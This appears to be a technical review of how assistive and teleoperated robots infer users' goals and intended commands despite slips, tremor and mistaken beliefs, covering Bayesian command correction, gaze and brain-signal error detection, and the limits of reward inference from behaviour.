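Overall, the full model's probabilities correlated more closely with people's average judgements (r = 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words) than those of any alternative, including versions of the model with one kind of error removed. In the maze, the version without planning errors and the version without action errors each did badly when the agent made the kind of error that version left out. In the word task, removing action errors worsened the fit most, even for mistakes of other kinds.

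When the agent's only errors in the maze were mistaken actions, the Boltzmann model and the version without planning errors matched people slightly better than the full model did. The Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans in the word task. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that the agent had to undo only one or two actions in those animations, so random action errors could explain them.

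The fitted settings also suggest that β is not a stable measure of how error-prone an agent is. Its best value was 0.125 in the maze and 2 in the word task, although each step carried the same penalty in both. The full model's best slip rate was 5 per cent in both tasks, but this is weak evidence that the slip rate is stable, since the researchers tried only three rates and 5 per cent was the lowest.

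A robot would need more than this model provides. The model assumes that a slip is equally likely to produce any other available action, whereas a real user may nearly always miss in the same direction. It includes mistaken goals only as temporary confusions, so it does not cover a user with a settled wish for a tablet based on a false memory. The evaluation also measured agreement with human observers, not how often the model improved a robot's help.

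Those observers could often infer the goal without being able to name the error. In the word task, they noticed 70 per cent of the mistakes the researchers asked them about, but correctly identified mistaken actions only 20 per cent of the time. They also had an easier job than a robot would, because the researchers had designed each animation to make one explanation more likely than the others.

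## Can behaviour alone reveal which kind of error occurred?

Suppose a user often steers a robot arm to put a cup down near a coaster, and the cup lands on average 5 centimetres to the right of the coaster's centre. The user may be aiming for the coaster with a joystick that pulls to the right, or they may like the cup beside the coaster. Recording more placements doesn't help to find out which.

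### What repetition cannot separate

A small model shows why:

landing point = goal + constant bias + noise

The point where the cup lands is the sum of the goal, a bias and noise. The goal is where the person wants the cup. The bias is an error that is the same every time, such as a pull in the joystick. The noise differs each time and averages to zero. Over many placements, the average landing point therefore approaches the goal plus the bias, and a robot can't separate the two using the recordings alone.

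The spread of the landing points has the same problem. People sometimes change their aim between placements, and those changes add to the scatter from motor noise. If the two are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total spread. These three users would leave matching records (all distances are in centimetres, measured to the right of the coaster's centre):

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
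|---|---|---|---|
| Average goal | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Constant bias | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Spread from changes of aim | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Spread from motor noise | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Average landing point** | **5** | **5** | **5** |
| **Total spread** | **5** | **5** | **5** |

A robot can still estimate the goal if its designers supply expectations about goals and biases. Suppose they expect goals to lie around the coaster's centre with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, and biases to lie around zero with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. With unlimited recordings, Bayes' rule puts the goal 3.2 centimetres to the right of the centre and attributes the other 1.8 of the 5 centimetres to bias. The designers' expectations alone determine this division, and the goal estimate still has a standard deviation of 2.4 centimetres, which more recordings cannot reduce.

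Other patterns help only if the designers assume something about people. If the cup lands 5 centimetres to the right of every coaster, a bias seems likely, but someone who keeps the left side of each coaster free for a spoon would produce the same pattern. Changes with practice can also help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people assume that their behaviour stays fixed, and it models the person as still learning. If a new user's placements move from 5 centimetres off centre to 1 centimetre, most of the original offset was probably bias, unless the user has changed their mind about where the cup should go.

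### Bounds on motor variability

To work out where each student in their eye-movement experiment ought to look, Wolf and colleagues needed to know how much the student's eyes would scatter around a fixed aim point. But students could also change their aim, gradually or suddenly, which would add to the measured scatter. One student alternated between the left and right edges of the bar, which would have looked like enormous motor noise, so the researchers left that student out of the calculation.

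For the others, they calculated two limits. The upper limit is the spread of a student's landing points around their overall average, which counts every change of aim as motor noise. The lower limit is the spread around a moving average that gives most weight to each movement and those immediately before and after it. This average follows changes in aim, but also some of the noise. If a student's aim never changed and the noise was independent from one movement to the next, the lower limit would be only about 70 per cent of the true spread. If a student's aim changed widely with every movement, even the lower limit could be too high.

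On average, the best place to look was 0.69 degrees from the middle of the bar under the lower limit and 1.10 degrees under the upper limit. A student who looked 0.9 degrees from the middle could therefore have been too cautious or too bold, depending on how much of their scatter was motor noise.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

The problem extends beyond landing points. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, so the planner contains all the person's skills, biases and errors. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any robot will know, could not rule out any reward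 function. For each one, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

For example, here are three explanations for a person who always steers towards the medicine bottle:

| What the person wants | How they choose actions |
|---|---|
| To reach the bottle | They always pick the best action |
| To stay away from the bottle | They always pick the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | They steer towards the bottle whatever they want |

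Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two, though they may seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, explanations like those in the table are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account needs a longer program, since it must describe the person's values and biases separately. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few more instructions, so a true account is never much simpler than one in which the person wants the exact opposite.

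Program length depends on the programming language, so the argument requires a "reasonable" language, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as reasonable. The first result, that any reward function can fit the behaviour, does not depend on simplicity.

Robots can still infer goals despite these two results, but designers have to add assumptions about people's values or errors that can't be learned from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The 10 per cent error rate for the unsteady user at the kitchen table was one. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

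Beliefs are also hard to infer from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world. Watching someone reach for their tablets may therefore not reveal whether they think a dose is due.

### How much damage does a wrong assumption do?

Every model of human error will be somewhat wrong, so designers need to know how far a small mistake in the model can throw off the robot's estimate of what the person wants. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that the estimate can be very wrong. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. The construction is contrived, because this person departs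 from the model at precisely the actions the robot observed.

They also found a condition that rules such cases out. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. The technical name for the condition is strong log-concavity, and under it:

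average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence

The divergence measures how much the person's real choices differ from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person reaches. The constant c is larger when actions reveal more about the reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so improving the model of the person is worthwhile.

The divergence is especially large when people do things to which the model assigns almost no probability. For the user whose hand jerks into a glass in one push out of ten, the divergence from the Boltzmann model with β = 2 is 1.7, all of it due to the accident. With β = 0.2, it is only 0.25, even though that model describes the user's deliberate pushes less well.

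Hong and colleagues tested the relationship with simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning, and then with ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled games and treated it as the true model of human play. They then changed the robot's assumed model in steps, from near-perfect play to this imitation. Because they knew where the landing pad was, they could measure the error in its inferred position, which shrank as the assumed model got closer to the imitation.

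That is encouraging, but each step blended in more of the right answer. A designer who adds tremor to a model of a real user but leaves out the user's confusion about the controls has no guarantee that the change makes the model more accurate.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward can move a reward function a long way by that measure without changing the person's preferences, and two sets of tiny rewards can be close together yet rank all the options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions give the same ranking of all possible ways of behaving.

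By this measure, the Boltzmann model can tolerate any error in β if the robot has a complete record of the person's behaviour and is free to rescale the values. Behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the values, so a robot that assumes twice the true β infers values half as large and still ranks everything correctly. A robot that has seen only two presses and has fixed values for each goal meets neither condition, so a wrong β can still send it to the wrong object.

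Even a tiny error in the model's assumptions about how the person discounts the future, or what they think their actions will do, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Some additions to a reward function cancel out completely for a person with one discount rate, so they don't change that person's behaviour. At a slightly different rate they don't fully cancel, and because the additions can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh the true reward. A similar argument applies to beliefs about the effects of actions, so a user who misunderstands the joystick is a particularly difficult case.

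These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that considering fewer reward functions might avoid them. A robot that only has to decide whether a person wants a cup or a bottle already considers fewer, but this helps only if the ones it considers include what the person wants.

### Blind spots and execution noise

A robot can learn more about why a person makes an error if it knows what they should be doing. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that separates two causes of error. A blind spot is a feature of the situation that the person cannot perceive, so they act sensibly on a false picture of the world. Execution noise covers errors they make despite having the right picture.

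The method assumes that a person with a given blind spot fills in the missing feature, then takes the best action for the world as they imagine it. With a probability between 1 and 40 per cent, they take a random action instead. The method then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of blind spots and noise from the recorded situations, actions and errors. A blind spot is more probable when mistakes recur in particular situations, and noise is more probable when they are scattered across all situations.

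The first test used a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. The agent also acted at random 10 per cent of the time. After 100 observations, the method gave a probability of 70 per cent to the correct blind spot, but it greatly overestimated the noise, with 40 per cent as the most likely rate. Estimating the noise was still useful, because a version that assumed almost none wrongly attributed the random actions to extra blind spots.

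In the second test, people studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen. The researchers had made the salt and sugar indistinguishable, so they knew one cause of error in advance. About 24 per cent of actions were errors. Confusing salt with sugar accounted for 7 percentage points, and other mistakes, such as forgotten ingredients, for 17. The method identified the exact set of blind spots about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for random guessing. It did nearly as well as a version given roughly the right noise rate.

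These results depend on the method's assumptions about slips. Suppose someone takes sugar instead of salt three times in a row. If they have a blind spot, meaning they can't tell the jars apart and choose at random, the probability of this is one in eight. If they slip 20 per cent of the time and a slip is equally likely to produce any of 15 actions, the probability is about one in 420,000, so the mistakes are roughly 50,000 times more likely with a blind spot. But if every slip lands on the neighbouring jar, and that jar is the sugar, the probability is one in 125, and the mistakes are only 16 times more likely with a blind spot. Motor errors often have a preferred direction, so assuming that slips land on a neighbour may be more accurate for a user with a joystick.

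Execution noise is also a broad category that includes carelessness, lack of practice and false beliefs that the method does not represent. Someone who has misremembered a recipe will repeat the same mistake, yet the researchers counted it as noise. The method can distinguish a slip from a false belief only once the goal is settled, because the observer must know the right action in every situation.

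### A known goal

A robot can make the goal known by setting the operator a calibration task, such as putting the cup on a marked spot. The average offset from the spot is then the bias. If the total spread is 5 centimetres, 25 placements estimate the bias with a standard error of 1 centimetre, and 100 placements reduce the error to half a centimetre. Trials with an assistive arm took roughly 10 to 40 seconds each in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), so 25 placements might take between 4 and 17 minutes.

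Calibration replaces one assumption with another, that the user errs the same way during the test and afterwards. For this reason, Wolf and colleagues chose not to run a separate calibration task. Without rewards, their wide bar would have given students no fixed place to aim. Telling students to look at its centre would have changed the direction and length of their eye movements, and therefore the scatter the researchers wanted to measure.

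### The person's own correction

Observing a correction requires nothing extra. If the arm swerves towards the bottle and the user immediately steers back, the swerve was probably unwanted, although a change of mind can look the same.

Corrections between movements are harder to recognise because of regression to the mean: an unusually bad movement is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one even if the person does nothing about it. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, students who saw the result of each movement returned to their usual landing point straight after a penalty, which does not by itself show that they corrected anything. Students who saw only summaries of their last 30 movements returned gradually. On the movement after a penalty, those who got a summary every 30 movements were still 0.34 degrees from their usual landing point, on the side nearer the penalty, and they drifted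 back even without feedback in between. Those who got an updated summary after every movement were still 0.17 degrees away. This comparison suggests that feedback about the single movement contributed to the immediate return. A robot would need a similar baseline for each user before it could treat a better second attempt as a correction.

A user who does not correct the arm may be satisfied, too tired to fix an error, or unaware of it.

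### Gaze

People usually look at things before reaching for them. *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) cites a study of sandwich-making in which people looked at the target for 87 per cent of reaches. Gaze is a less reliable sign of the target in teleoperation, because operators often watch the robot and can finish a task without looking at the object they want, especially when they have done the task before.

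Aronson and Admoni had people steer an arm to one of two cups with help based on the joystick, on gaze or on both. When gaze revealed the goal early enough, people finished sooner and with less input if the help used both signals than if it used the joystick alone. But in many trials gaze never revealed enough to predict the goal, and help based only on gaze worked poorly. Other comparisons conflict. In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni (2021) predicted goals better from gaze than from the control input, while Razin and Feigh found that the robot's motion was a better guide than gaze and that adding gaze brought no improvement.

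Gaze may also reveal that something has gone wrong, without showing what the person wanted. In case studies reported in *Gaze for error detection during human-robot shared manipulation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2018), operators' gaze departed from its usual pattern when something unexpected happened. *A Real-Time Error Prevention System for Gaze-Based Interaction in Virtual Reality* (2026) cites work that classified users' errors from their gaze at rates well above chance. Beating chance is a low standard for a robot that must act on each classification, because false alarms can outnumber real errors when errors are rare.

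Eye-tracking equipment need not burden the operator. Genua and colleagues fixed an eye tracker to the operator's monitor, which suits people who work through a screen. But a system may still select the wrong object because of reflexive eye movements, distraction, stress, overlapping objects or limited accuracy, according to *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025). The cup and bottle are therefore hardest to tell apart by gaze when they are close together, which is also when a small slip of the hand matters most.

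### Error signals in the brain

When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response within about half a second, which scalp electrodes can record. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) reviews recordings of this response after people's own hasty mistakes, after a machine carried out the wrong command and after a movement failed to reach its goal. The review did not find a consistent waveform for each kind of error that would let a robot tell a slip of the hand from a misreading of the command. Even similar experiments produced different peaks.

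Detecting that an error of any kind has occurred is more feasible, though far from reliable. In one experiment, three healthy people watched a cursor that moved the wrong way 20 per cent of the time, and a computer detected their responses to single movements with an average accuracy of 76 per cent. If it was equally accurate for right and wrong movements, only 44 per cent of its alarms were genuine, because right movements were four times as common. In another experiment, with eight healthy people, accuracy was 68 per cent after an average of 202 calibration trials. A version that calibrated itself during use reached more correct targets than the standard one (on average, 6.9 against 4.0), but also more wrong ones (1.5 against 0.1).

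In both experiments, participants watched a machine make errors that the experimenters could identify, and made no motor errors themselves. Detection might work differently for people steering a robot. The signal also would not reveal a mistaken intention, because someone who wrongly believes a dose is due has no reason to register an error when the arm reaches the bottle.

### Controls that make commands more informative

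A command can be ambiguous even when the user has done nothing wrong. Suppose the cup is ahead and to the left, the bottle is ahead and to the right, and the joystick is in a mode that moves the arm only forwards or up and down. The user will push the joystick forwards whether they want the cup or the bottle. Aronson and Admoni point out that the robot could already be moving diagonally if it had the goal, but the interface prevents the user from indicating which object they want.

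Gopinath and Argall's robot can switch to a mode that reveals more about the user's goal. It simulates how a push in each direction would change the probabilities it assigns to the goals, then selects the mode that would separate those probabilities most. In this example, that is the mode for moving left and right.

Eight people tried this on reaching and pouring tasks, where they could ask the robot to switch modes whenever they liked, and they made real errors. With a head-operated switch, they needed significantly fewer button presses than when they made every mode change themselves. With a joystick, the presses needed to make requests offset this reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. People succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials with the new option and 97.9 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some users switched out of the mode the robot had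 chosen before giving any commands in it.

This approach helps to identify which goal the operator has, but not whether a given input was a slip. It may even make slips more harmful, because an accidental push to the right in the revealing mode counts as strong evidence that the operator wants the bottle, while an accidental push forwards would have changed little.

### Asking

The robot can also ask users what they want. Gopinath and Argall mention laser pointers, on-screen clicks and spoken language as ways for people to state their goals. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe a wheelchair that proposes one action after another until the user accepts one.

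Asking the user a question interrupts them, and how much the answer helps depends on how reliably they can give it. Suppose a slip has left the robot 80 per cent sure that the user wants the bottle, so it asks and receives the answer no. If the user replied with the same unreliable switch, which goes wrong 20 per cent of the time, the probability that they want the bottle falls only to 50 per cent. If they replied by voice and the system mishears 2 per cent of answers, it falls to 8 per cent.

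The wording of the robot's question determines which error the answer can reveal. If the user says yes to "Do you want the medicine bottle?", they probably steered the arm toward it on purpose, but they may have forgotten the tablet they took at breakfast. Asking "Have you already taken one today?" tests the belief directly, but a person who has forgotten will sincerely answer no. To catch that mistake, the robot needs evidence that depends on neither the user's movements nor their memory, such as a count of the tablets left in the bottle.

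## How can an assistive robot recover the command a person meant to give?

An assistive robot can use what it knows about the task and the person's errors to estimate the command they meant to give, since it cannot stop to ask after every breath or push of a joystick. Gopinath and colleagues built a system that does this for a sip-and-puff switch.

### Working back from a breath

The model starts with a task action, which is what the person wants the robot to do next, such as move forwards or change mode. The person chooses a breath to bring this about (the intended command), and the switch records a breath (the measured command). Three tables of probabilities connect these steps:

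| Table | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control policy | The probability of each task action, given the person's goals and beliefs | Someone whose robot has reached a corner will probably want to change direction |
| Internal model of the controls | The probability of each intended command, given the task action | Someone who wants to change mode usually remembers that this takes a hard puff |
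| Input distortion model | The probability of each measured command, given the intended command | One soft puff in five comes out hard |

When the switch records a breath, the robot uses Bayes' rule to work out which action the person wanted:

P(action | measured) ∝ P(action) × Σ [P(measured | intended) × P(intended | action)]

The sum covers every breath the person might have intended. The ∝ sign means the robot still has to rescale the results so they add up to one.

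The robot then picks the most probable action and looks up the breath that should produce it. If the switch recorded that same breath, the robot carries out the action. If the two differ, the robot calculates the entropy of the probabilities, which is 0 bits when one action is certain and 1 bit when two actions are equally likely. If the entropy is above a set threshold, the inference is too uncertain for the robot to intervene, so it follows the recorded breath. If the entropy is below the threshold, the robot either blocks the command by doing nothing or corrects it by carrying out the action it inferred.

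### When does the robot overrule the user?

Suppose a soft puff moves the robot, a hard puff changes its mode, and the switch has just recorded a hard puff. The switch records a hard puff 85 per cent of the time when the user means to give one, and 20 per cent of the time when they mean to give a soft one. For simplicity, suppose also that the user knows the controls perfectly and wants one of these two actions.

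If the task makes a mode change 10 per cent likely beforehand, the weight for a deliberate hard puff is 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, and the weight for a soft puff that came out hard is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The chance that the user meant to change mode is therefore 0.085 ÷ 0.265, or 32 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the robot responds to the same breath in different ways, depending on the prior:

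| Chance of a mode change before the puff | Chance that the user meant it | Entropy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.40 bits | Blocks or corrects the command |
| 10% | 32% | 0.91 bits | Changes mode, because it is too unsure to intervene |
| 50% | 81% | 0.70 bits | Changes mode, because this is the likelier action |

In the middle row, a slip is about twice as likely as a deliberate command, but the robot still obeys because its threshold of 0.5 bits requires it to be 89 per cent sure of a slip before it intervenes. For this user, it reaches that level only when the prior is below about 3 per cent. The user's breath and the error rates are the same in every row, so only the prior determines whether the robot overrules the person.

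Wherever the prior probability of a deliberate mode change is 2 per cent, the robot therefore overrules every hard puff, including the ones the user means. Trying again does not help, because the calculation does not include earlier breaths. A designer could fix this by using the 8 per cent posterior from the first puff as the prior for the second. A second hard puff would then raise the probability to 27 per cent, with an entropy of 0.84 bits, and the robot would obey. But this treats the two breaths as independent, so someone who kept puffing too hard by mistake would get an unwanted mode change on the second try.

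Suppose the user also forgets the controls sometimes and chooses the wrong breath one time in ten. Someone who wants to move then produces a recorded hard puff 26.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.85), and someone who wants to change mode produces one 78.5 per cent of the time. A hard puff is now about 3 times as likely from someone who wants a mode change, down from 4.25 times, so the robot overrules the user whenever the prior probability of a mode change is below about 4 per cent. The robot does not have to work out whether the user forgot the control or the breath went wrong, because the correction is the same in both cases.

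### Measuring a user's errors

Gopinath and colleagues filled in the second and third tables using the two tests described at the start of this report, one of knowledge of the controls and one of producing a named breath. Participants had five seconds per response. They repeated the training and the controls test until they reached a minimum standard, so the tables describe people who had largely learned the controls. They got no feedback in the breath test.

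These tables can be too rough for the decisions that depend on them. If a user gives four hard puffs in response to 20 prompts for a soft one, the estimated slip rate is 20 per cent, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the true rate is 11 per cent, a hard puff is stronger evidence that the user meant it than the robot assumes. At a prior of 2 per cent, the entropy is then 0.57 bits rather than 0.40, and the robot should have let the command through.

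A table may also stop applying when the controls change. In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues compared a joystick, a head-operated switch array and a sip-and-puff switch. When they limited the joystick and head array to the same few commands as the sip-and-puff switch, people performed about equally with all three, and worse than with the usual joystick and head-array controls. Errors therefore depend on how designers assign commands, as well as on the device.

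*The Interface Usage Skills Test* (2022) describes open-source software that lets clinicians take such measurements on an ordinary phone, tablet or computer. The tasks are simulated and have a single known goal, so the way a real wheelchair moves does not affect the scores. This isolates the interface but leaves out conditions that matter in daily use. In an earlier version of their paper, Gopinath and colleagues list fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw among the causes of unintended commands from breath switches.

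### Blocking and correcting

The ten people who took these tests then used the breath switch to steer a simulated point robot along set paths. They could move it in two directions and rotate it, but only one motion at a time. Each person had 50 seconds per trial and did 12 trials without help, 12 with blocking and 12 with correction, for 360 trials across the group. The participants made real errors, but Gopinath and colleagues do not report whether any of them had a motor impairment.

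With correction, participants finished soonest, ended closest to the goal, succeeded most often and reported the least mental workload. Trials took longest with blocking, although the paper's abstract reports that both kinds of help shortened completion times. Gopinath and colleagues think blocking was slow because people got stuck when they kept choosing the wrong mode change and the robot kept blocking it. Without help, they could reach the right mode by repeating the mistake, because two steps anticlockwise through the three modes led to the same mode as one step clockwise.

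Participants nevertheless rated blocking as easier and more efficient than no help, and most strongly preferred correction. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that blocking could help in rehabilitation, because users still have to find the right command themselves, while correction suits urgent tasks such as crossing a road in a powered wheelchair. The study did not test whether blocking helped anyone learn.

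The larger limitation is that the experimenters prescribed the path, so the robot had the right command at every step before the person breathed. Every successful trial with help used exactly five mode changes, the fewest possible, while people without help used up to three times as many. A robot that followed the path without using the person's breaths would also have finished. The study shows that correcting slips helps people when the robot already has the correct command, but not how often it could recover an intended command where no one has prescribed the path, as in someone's kitchen. The robot would then have to get its prior by inferring the person's goal from the same unreliable commands it is trying to correct.

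In simulations, Gopinath and colleagues varied how often a user chose the wrong breath and how often the interface altered it. The simulated user needed the fewest steps with correction and the most without help, but the advantage of correction shrank as the user's knowledge of the controls got worse. If a person chooses breaths almost at random, the robot can learn little about what they want it to do, even from a perfect record of the breaths they meant to send.

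### When the person has the wrong idea of the controls

Reddy and colleagues trace errors to false beliefs about the controls. They first record a person doing tasks with known goals, then search for physical rules under which the person's actions would have been close to the best ones, using the Boltzmann model to allow for some random error. The machine uses these rules to infer where the person expects each new command to lead. If a user has left and right reversed, for instance, the machine swaps them. It does not need to know the final goal, because it considers only where the person expects to be a moment later.

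Many beliefs about what commands do can explain the same actions. If the person does only one task, the machine could infer that they expect every command to take them straight to the target, which would explain anything they did. Reddy and colleagues address this by recording several tasks and, in some versions, by assuming that people's beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

The method was tested on simulated users programmed with specific false beliefs. One steered a moving point as though it had no inertia, so the point overshot the target and swung back and forth. The method correctly inferred this belief and helped the user move the point almost straight to the target. Another user had the labels of four direction buttons scrambled. The method worked better when the scrambling was the same everywhere than when it varied by location.

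Twelve people each played 45 rounds of Lunar Lander with help and 45 without, trying to land at one of nine known sites. Without help, they often crashed, as if they had underestimated gravity, and a slower version of the game's physics best explained their actions. With help based on this slower version, they landed far more often. Their ratings fit the idea that the help was recovering the actions they meant to take. With help, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7, while their agreement with "My actions were carried out" did not change significantly.

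The experiment cannot show that the players believed the game was slower, because nobody knew their true beliefs. Someone with slow reactions might produce a similar record to someone who expects the lander to fall slowly. Players took 18 actions a minute without help and 84 when the assistance slowed the lander down, so speed may have been part of the problem. The model that Reddy and colleagues fitted to each player matched the one they had fitted to earlier players, which could mean that everyone shared the same false belief or that human hands and eyes are too slow for this game.

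The method treats every command as deliberate, so if a user pressed the wrong button by accident, the machine would produce the result the user expected from that button. The method also assumes that the user's beliefs about the controls stay fixed, so it would need new recordings as a beginner learned the controls.

One version of the method uses the action a person took to estimate which action they would have chosen if they had understood the controls. It does this with a table that maps observed actions to intended ones. A table fitted only to ordinary use could combine the effects of false beliefs and slips without separating them. Gopinath and colleagues could separate the two because they had tested each on its own.

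### Filtering out tremor

A robot can remove some errors without knowing anything about the task or the user's beliefs. Tremor has a rhythm, so averaging the joystick signal over one full cycle cancels the shaking. For a tremor of 5 cycles per second, the average would cover 0.2 seconds. Here is how much of various movements would remain in the signal:

| Movement | Share that remains |
|---|---|
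| Tremor at 5 cycles per second | None |
| Tremor at 4 cycles per second | 23% |
| Deliberate movement back and forth, twice a second | 76% |
| Muscle spasm that holds the joystick to one side for 2 seconds | Nearly all |

The filter works perfectly only if the tremor stays at the expected frequency. It also delays every movement by about 0.1 seconds and weakens quick, deliberate ones. No filter of this kind would help with a spasm, a wrong button press or a joystick that always pulls to the right.

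Another option is to discard all movements below a certain size. *RoboTwin* (2025) objects that this filter also removes the tiny deliberate movements that brain surgeons need. Its system instead makes the robot move less than the operator's hand and magnifies the operator's view so that small movements are easy to see.

Scaling the movement down has the advantage that the robot does not have to decide which movements the person meant. Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, tested a device of this kind for eye surgery. A surgeon's hand tremor spans 100 to 200 micrometres, while one membrane of the retina is only 2 to 3 micrometres thick. The amount of scaling depends on how deep the instrument is:

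hand movement ÷ tip movement = g × l ÷ L

Here g is the reduction in angle, set to 3, and l is the 100-millimetre distance from the device's pivot to the surgeon's grip. L is the distance from the point where the instrument enters the eye to the instrument's tip. When L is 20 millimetres, the hand moves 15 times as far as the tip, so a tremor of 150 micrometres at the grip becomes 10 micrometres at the tip. Deliberate movements shrink by the same factor, so the surgeon has to make larger ones and gains precision only if the tremor does not grow with them.

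Three eye surgeons, six trainees and seven novices steered an instrument to five known targets in a simulated eye, both by hand and through the robot. Everyone reached all five targets both ways without injuring the retina or lens. With the robot, however, they took three times as long and made 3.5 times as many separate movements, and their fingers moved about twice as much. A speed limit in the robot's settings accounted for some of this. Hoxha and colleagues also point out that the amount of tremor depends on where in the system it is measured. A designer who wants to measure a user's hand tremor should therefore do so at the handle, because the robot's motion may look steady while the hand is working hard.

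Other surgical robots combine scaling with other kinds of assistance, so it is hard to tell how much the scaling contributes. *Robotic Tele-Operation for Upper Aerodigestive Tract Microsurgery* (2026) reports much less vibration when people grasped small bumps on silicone vocal folds through a robot than when they held the forceps themselves. But the robot could also lock its arm in place during a grasp, which would reduce vibration however much the operator's hand shook. *Haptic bilateral teleoperation system for free-hand dental procedures* (2025) describes a system that filters the operator's hand position before sending it to the robot, which would otherwise reproduce the operator's tremor.

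These systems mainly deal with the slight tremor of healthy hands. *A Transparent 3-DoF Assistive Device for Upper-Limb Tremor and Ataxia Compensation* (2026) describes a device for people with tremor caused by illness or with ataxia, a loss of coordination. Its tests measured how well the device could produce forces at 4 cycles per second, a frequency within the range of tremor, but compensating for a real tremor remains future work. Ataxia may be harder to filter than tremor because its movements lack a regular rhythm and so look more like deliberate ones.

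### Commands that vary continuously

A breath switch has only four commands, so a designer can list every possible slip, but a joystick or brain implant can send any direction and speed, which is too many to list. Some earlier systems, like the brain-controlled arm described above, handed control back to the user when a command differed from the robot's prediction by more than a set threshold, and treated smaller differences as noise.

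Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, reject this approach, although their own earlier system used it, because noise can exceed the threshold too. Their new system predicts the user's next movement from the path so far and the surroundings, then adjusts that prediction according to the command:

estimated command = prediction + K × (measured command − prediction)

K = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of input noise)

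Suppose the system predicts no sideways movement, but the user's joystick calls for 40 centimetres per second to the right. The interface's noise has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres per second. The result depends on how precise the prediction is:

| Standard deviation of the prediction | K | Estimated command |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm/s | 0.69 | 28 cm/s to the right |
| 10 cm/s | 0.20 | 8 cm/s to the right |
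| 2 cm/s | 0.01 | 0.4 cm/s to the right |

As with the breath switch, the robot can obey or almost ignore the same command from the same user, depending on what it expected. But this rule has no threshold at which the robot suddenly starts obeying. If the user commanded twice the speed with the joystick, the estimate would double.

People can often reach a goal by more than one route, so the system keeps several predictions at once. If a user could pass an obstacle on either side, a push to the right makes the right-hand route more probable, and the system adjusts its prediction for that route. Averaging that push with a prediction to the left could send the robot straight into the obstacle. Finally, the system chooses the most probable movement that will not cause a collision.

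In the main test, 26 novices used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to assigned targets. They succeeded in 97.3 per cent of trials with the new system, 94.6 per cent without help, and 94.2 per cent with another system that combined hindsight optimisation with a force that pushed the robot away from obstacles. Nineteen of the 26 liked the new system best.

Without help, every failure was a collision. With the new system there were no collisions, but participants ran out of moves in 2.7 per cent of trials. In the failures that Song and colleagues show, the system had become overconfident in its prediction. It either stopped the user from taking another route around an obstacle or held the robot near an object the user did not want. Song and colleagues blame the training data, which came from a path-planning program rather than from people, so the system learned the program's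 patterns and treated users' different choices as noise. They expect training on each user's own movements to prevent this.

This was a mild test of how well the system recovers intended commands. Healthy people rarely press the wrong arrow key, and the rule against collisions would have prevented some failures even if the system inferred the user's commands poorly.

A second test used noisier commands. Two monkeys used electrodes implanted in their brains to steer a simulated robot around an obstacle to set targets. Over 1,976 trials, they succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time with help and 42.0 per cent without it. Here too, the system briefly took full control whenever a command was about to cause a collision, so the improvement does not measure how accurately it recovered what the monkeys meant.

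The formula also describes noise as a bell curve centred on the intended command. This suits small, frequent errors, but pressing the opposite button is a rare and very large error, so the formula would need a separate probability for such slips.

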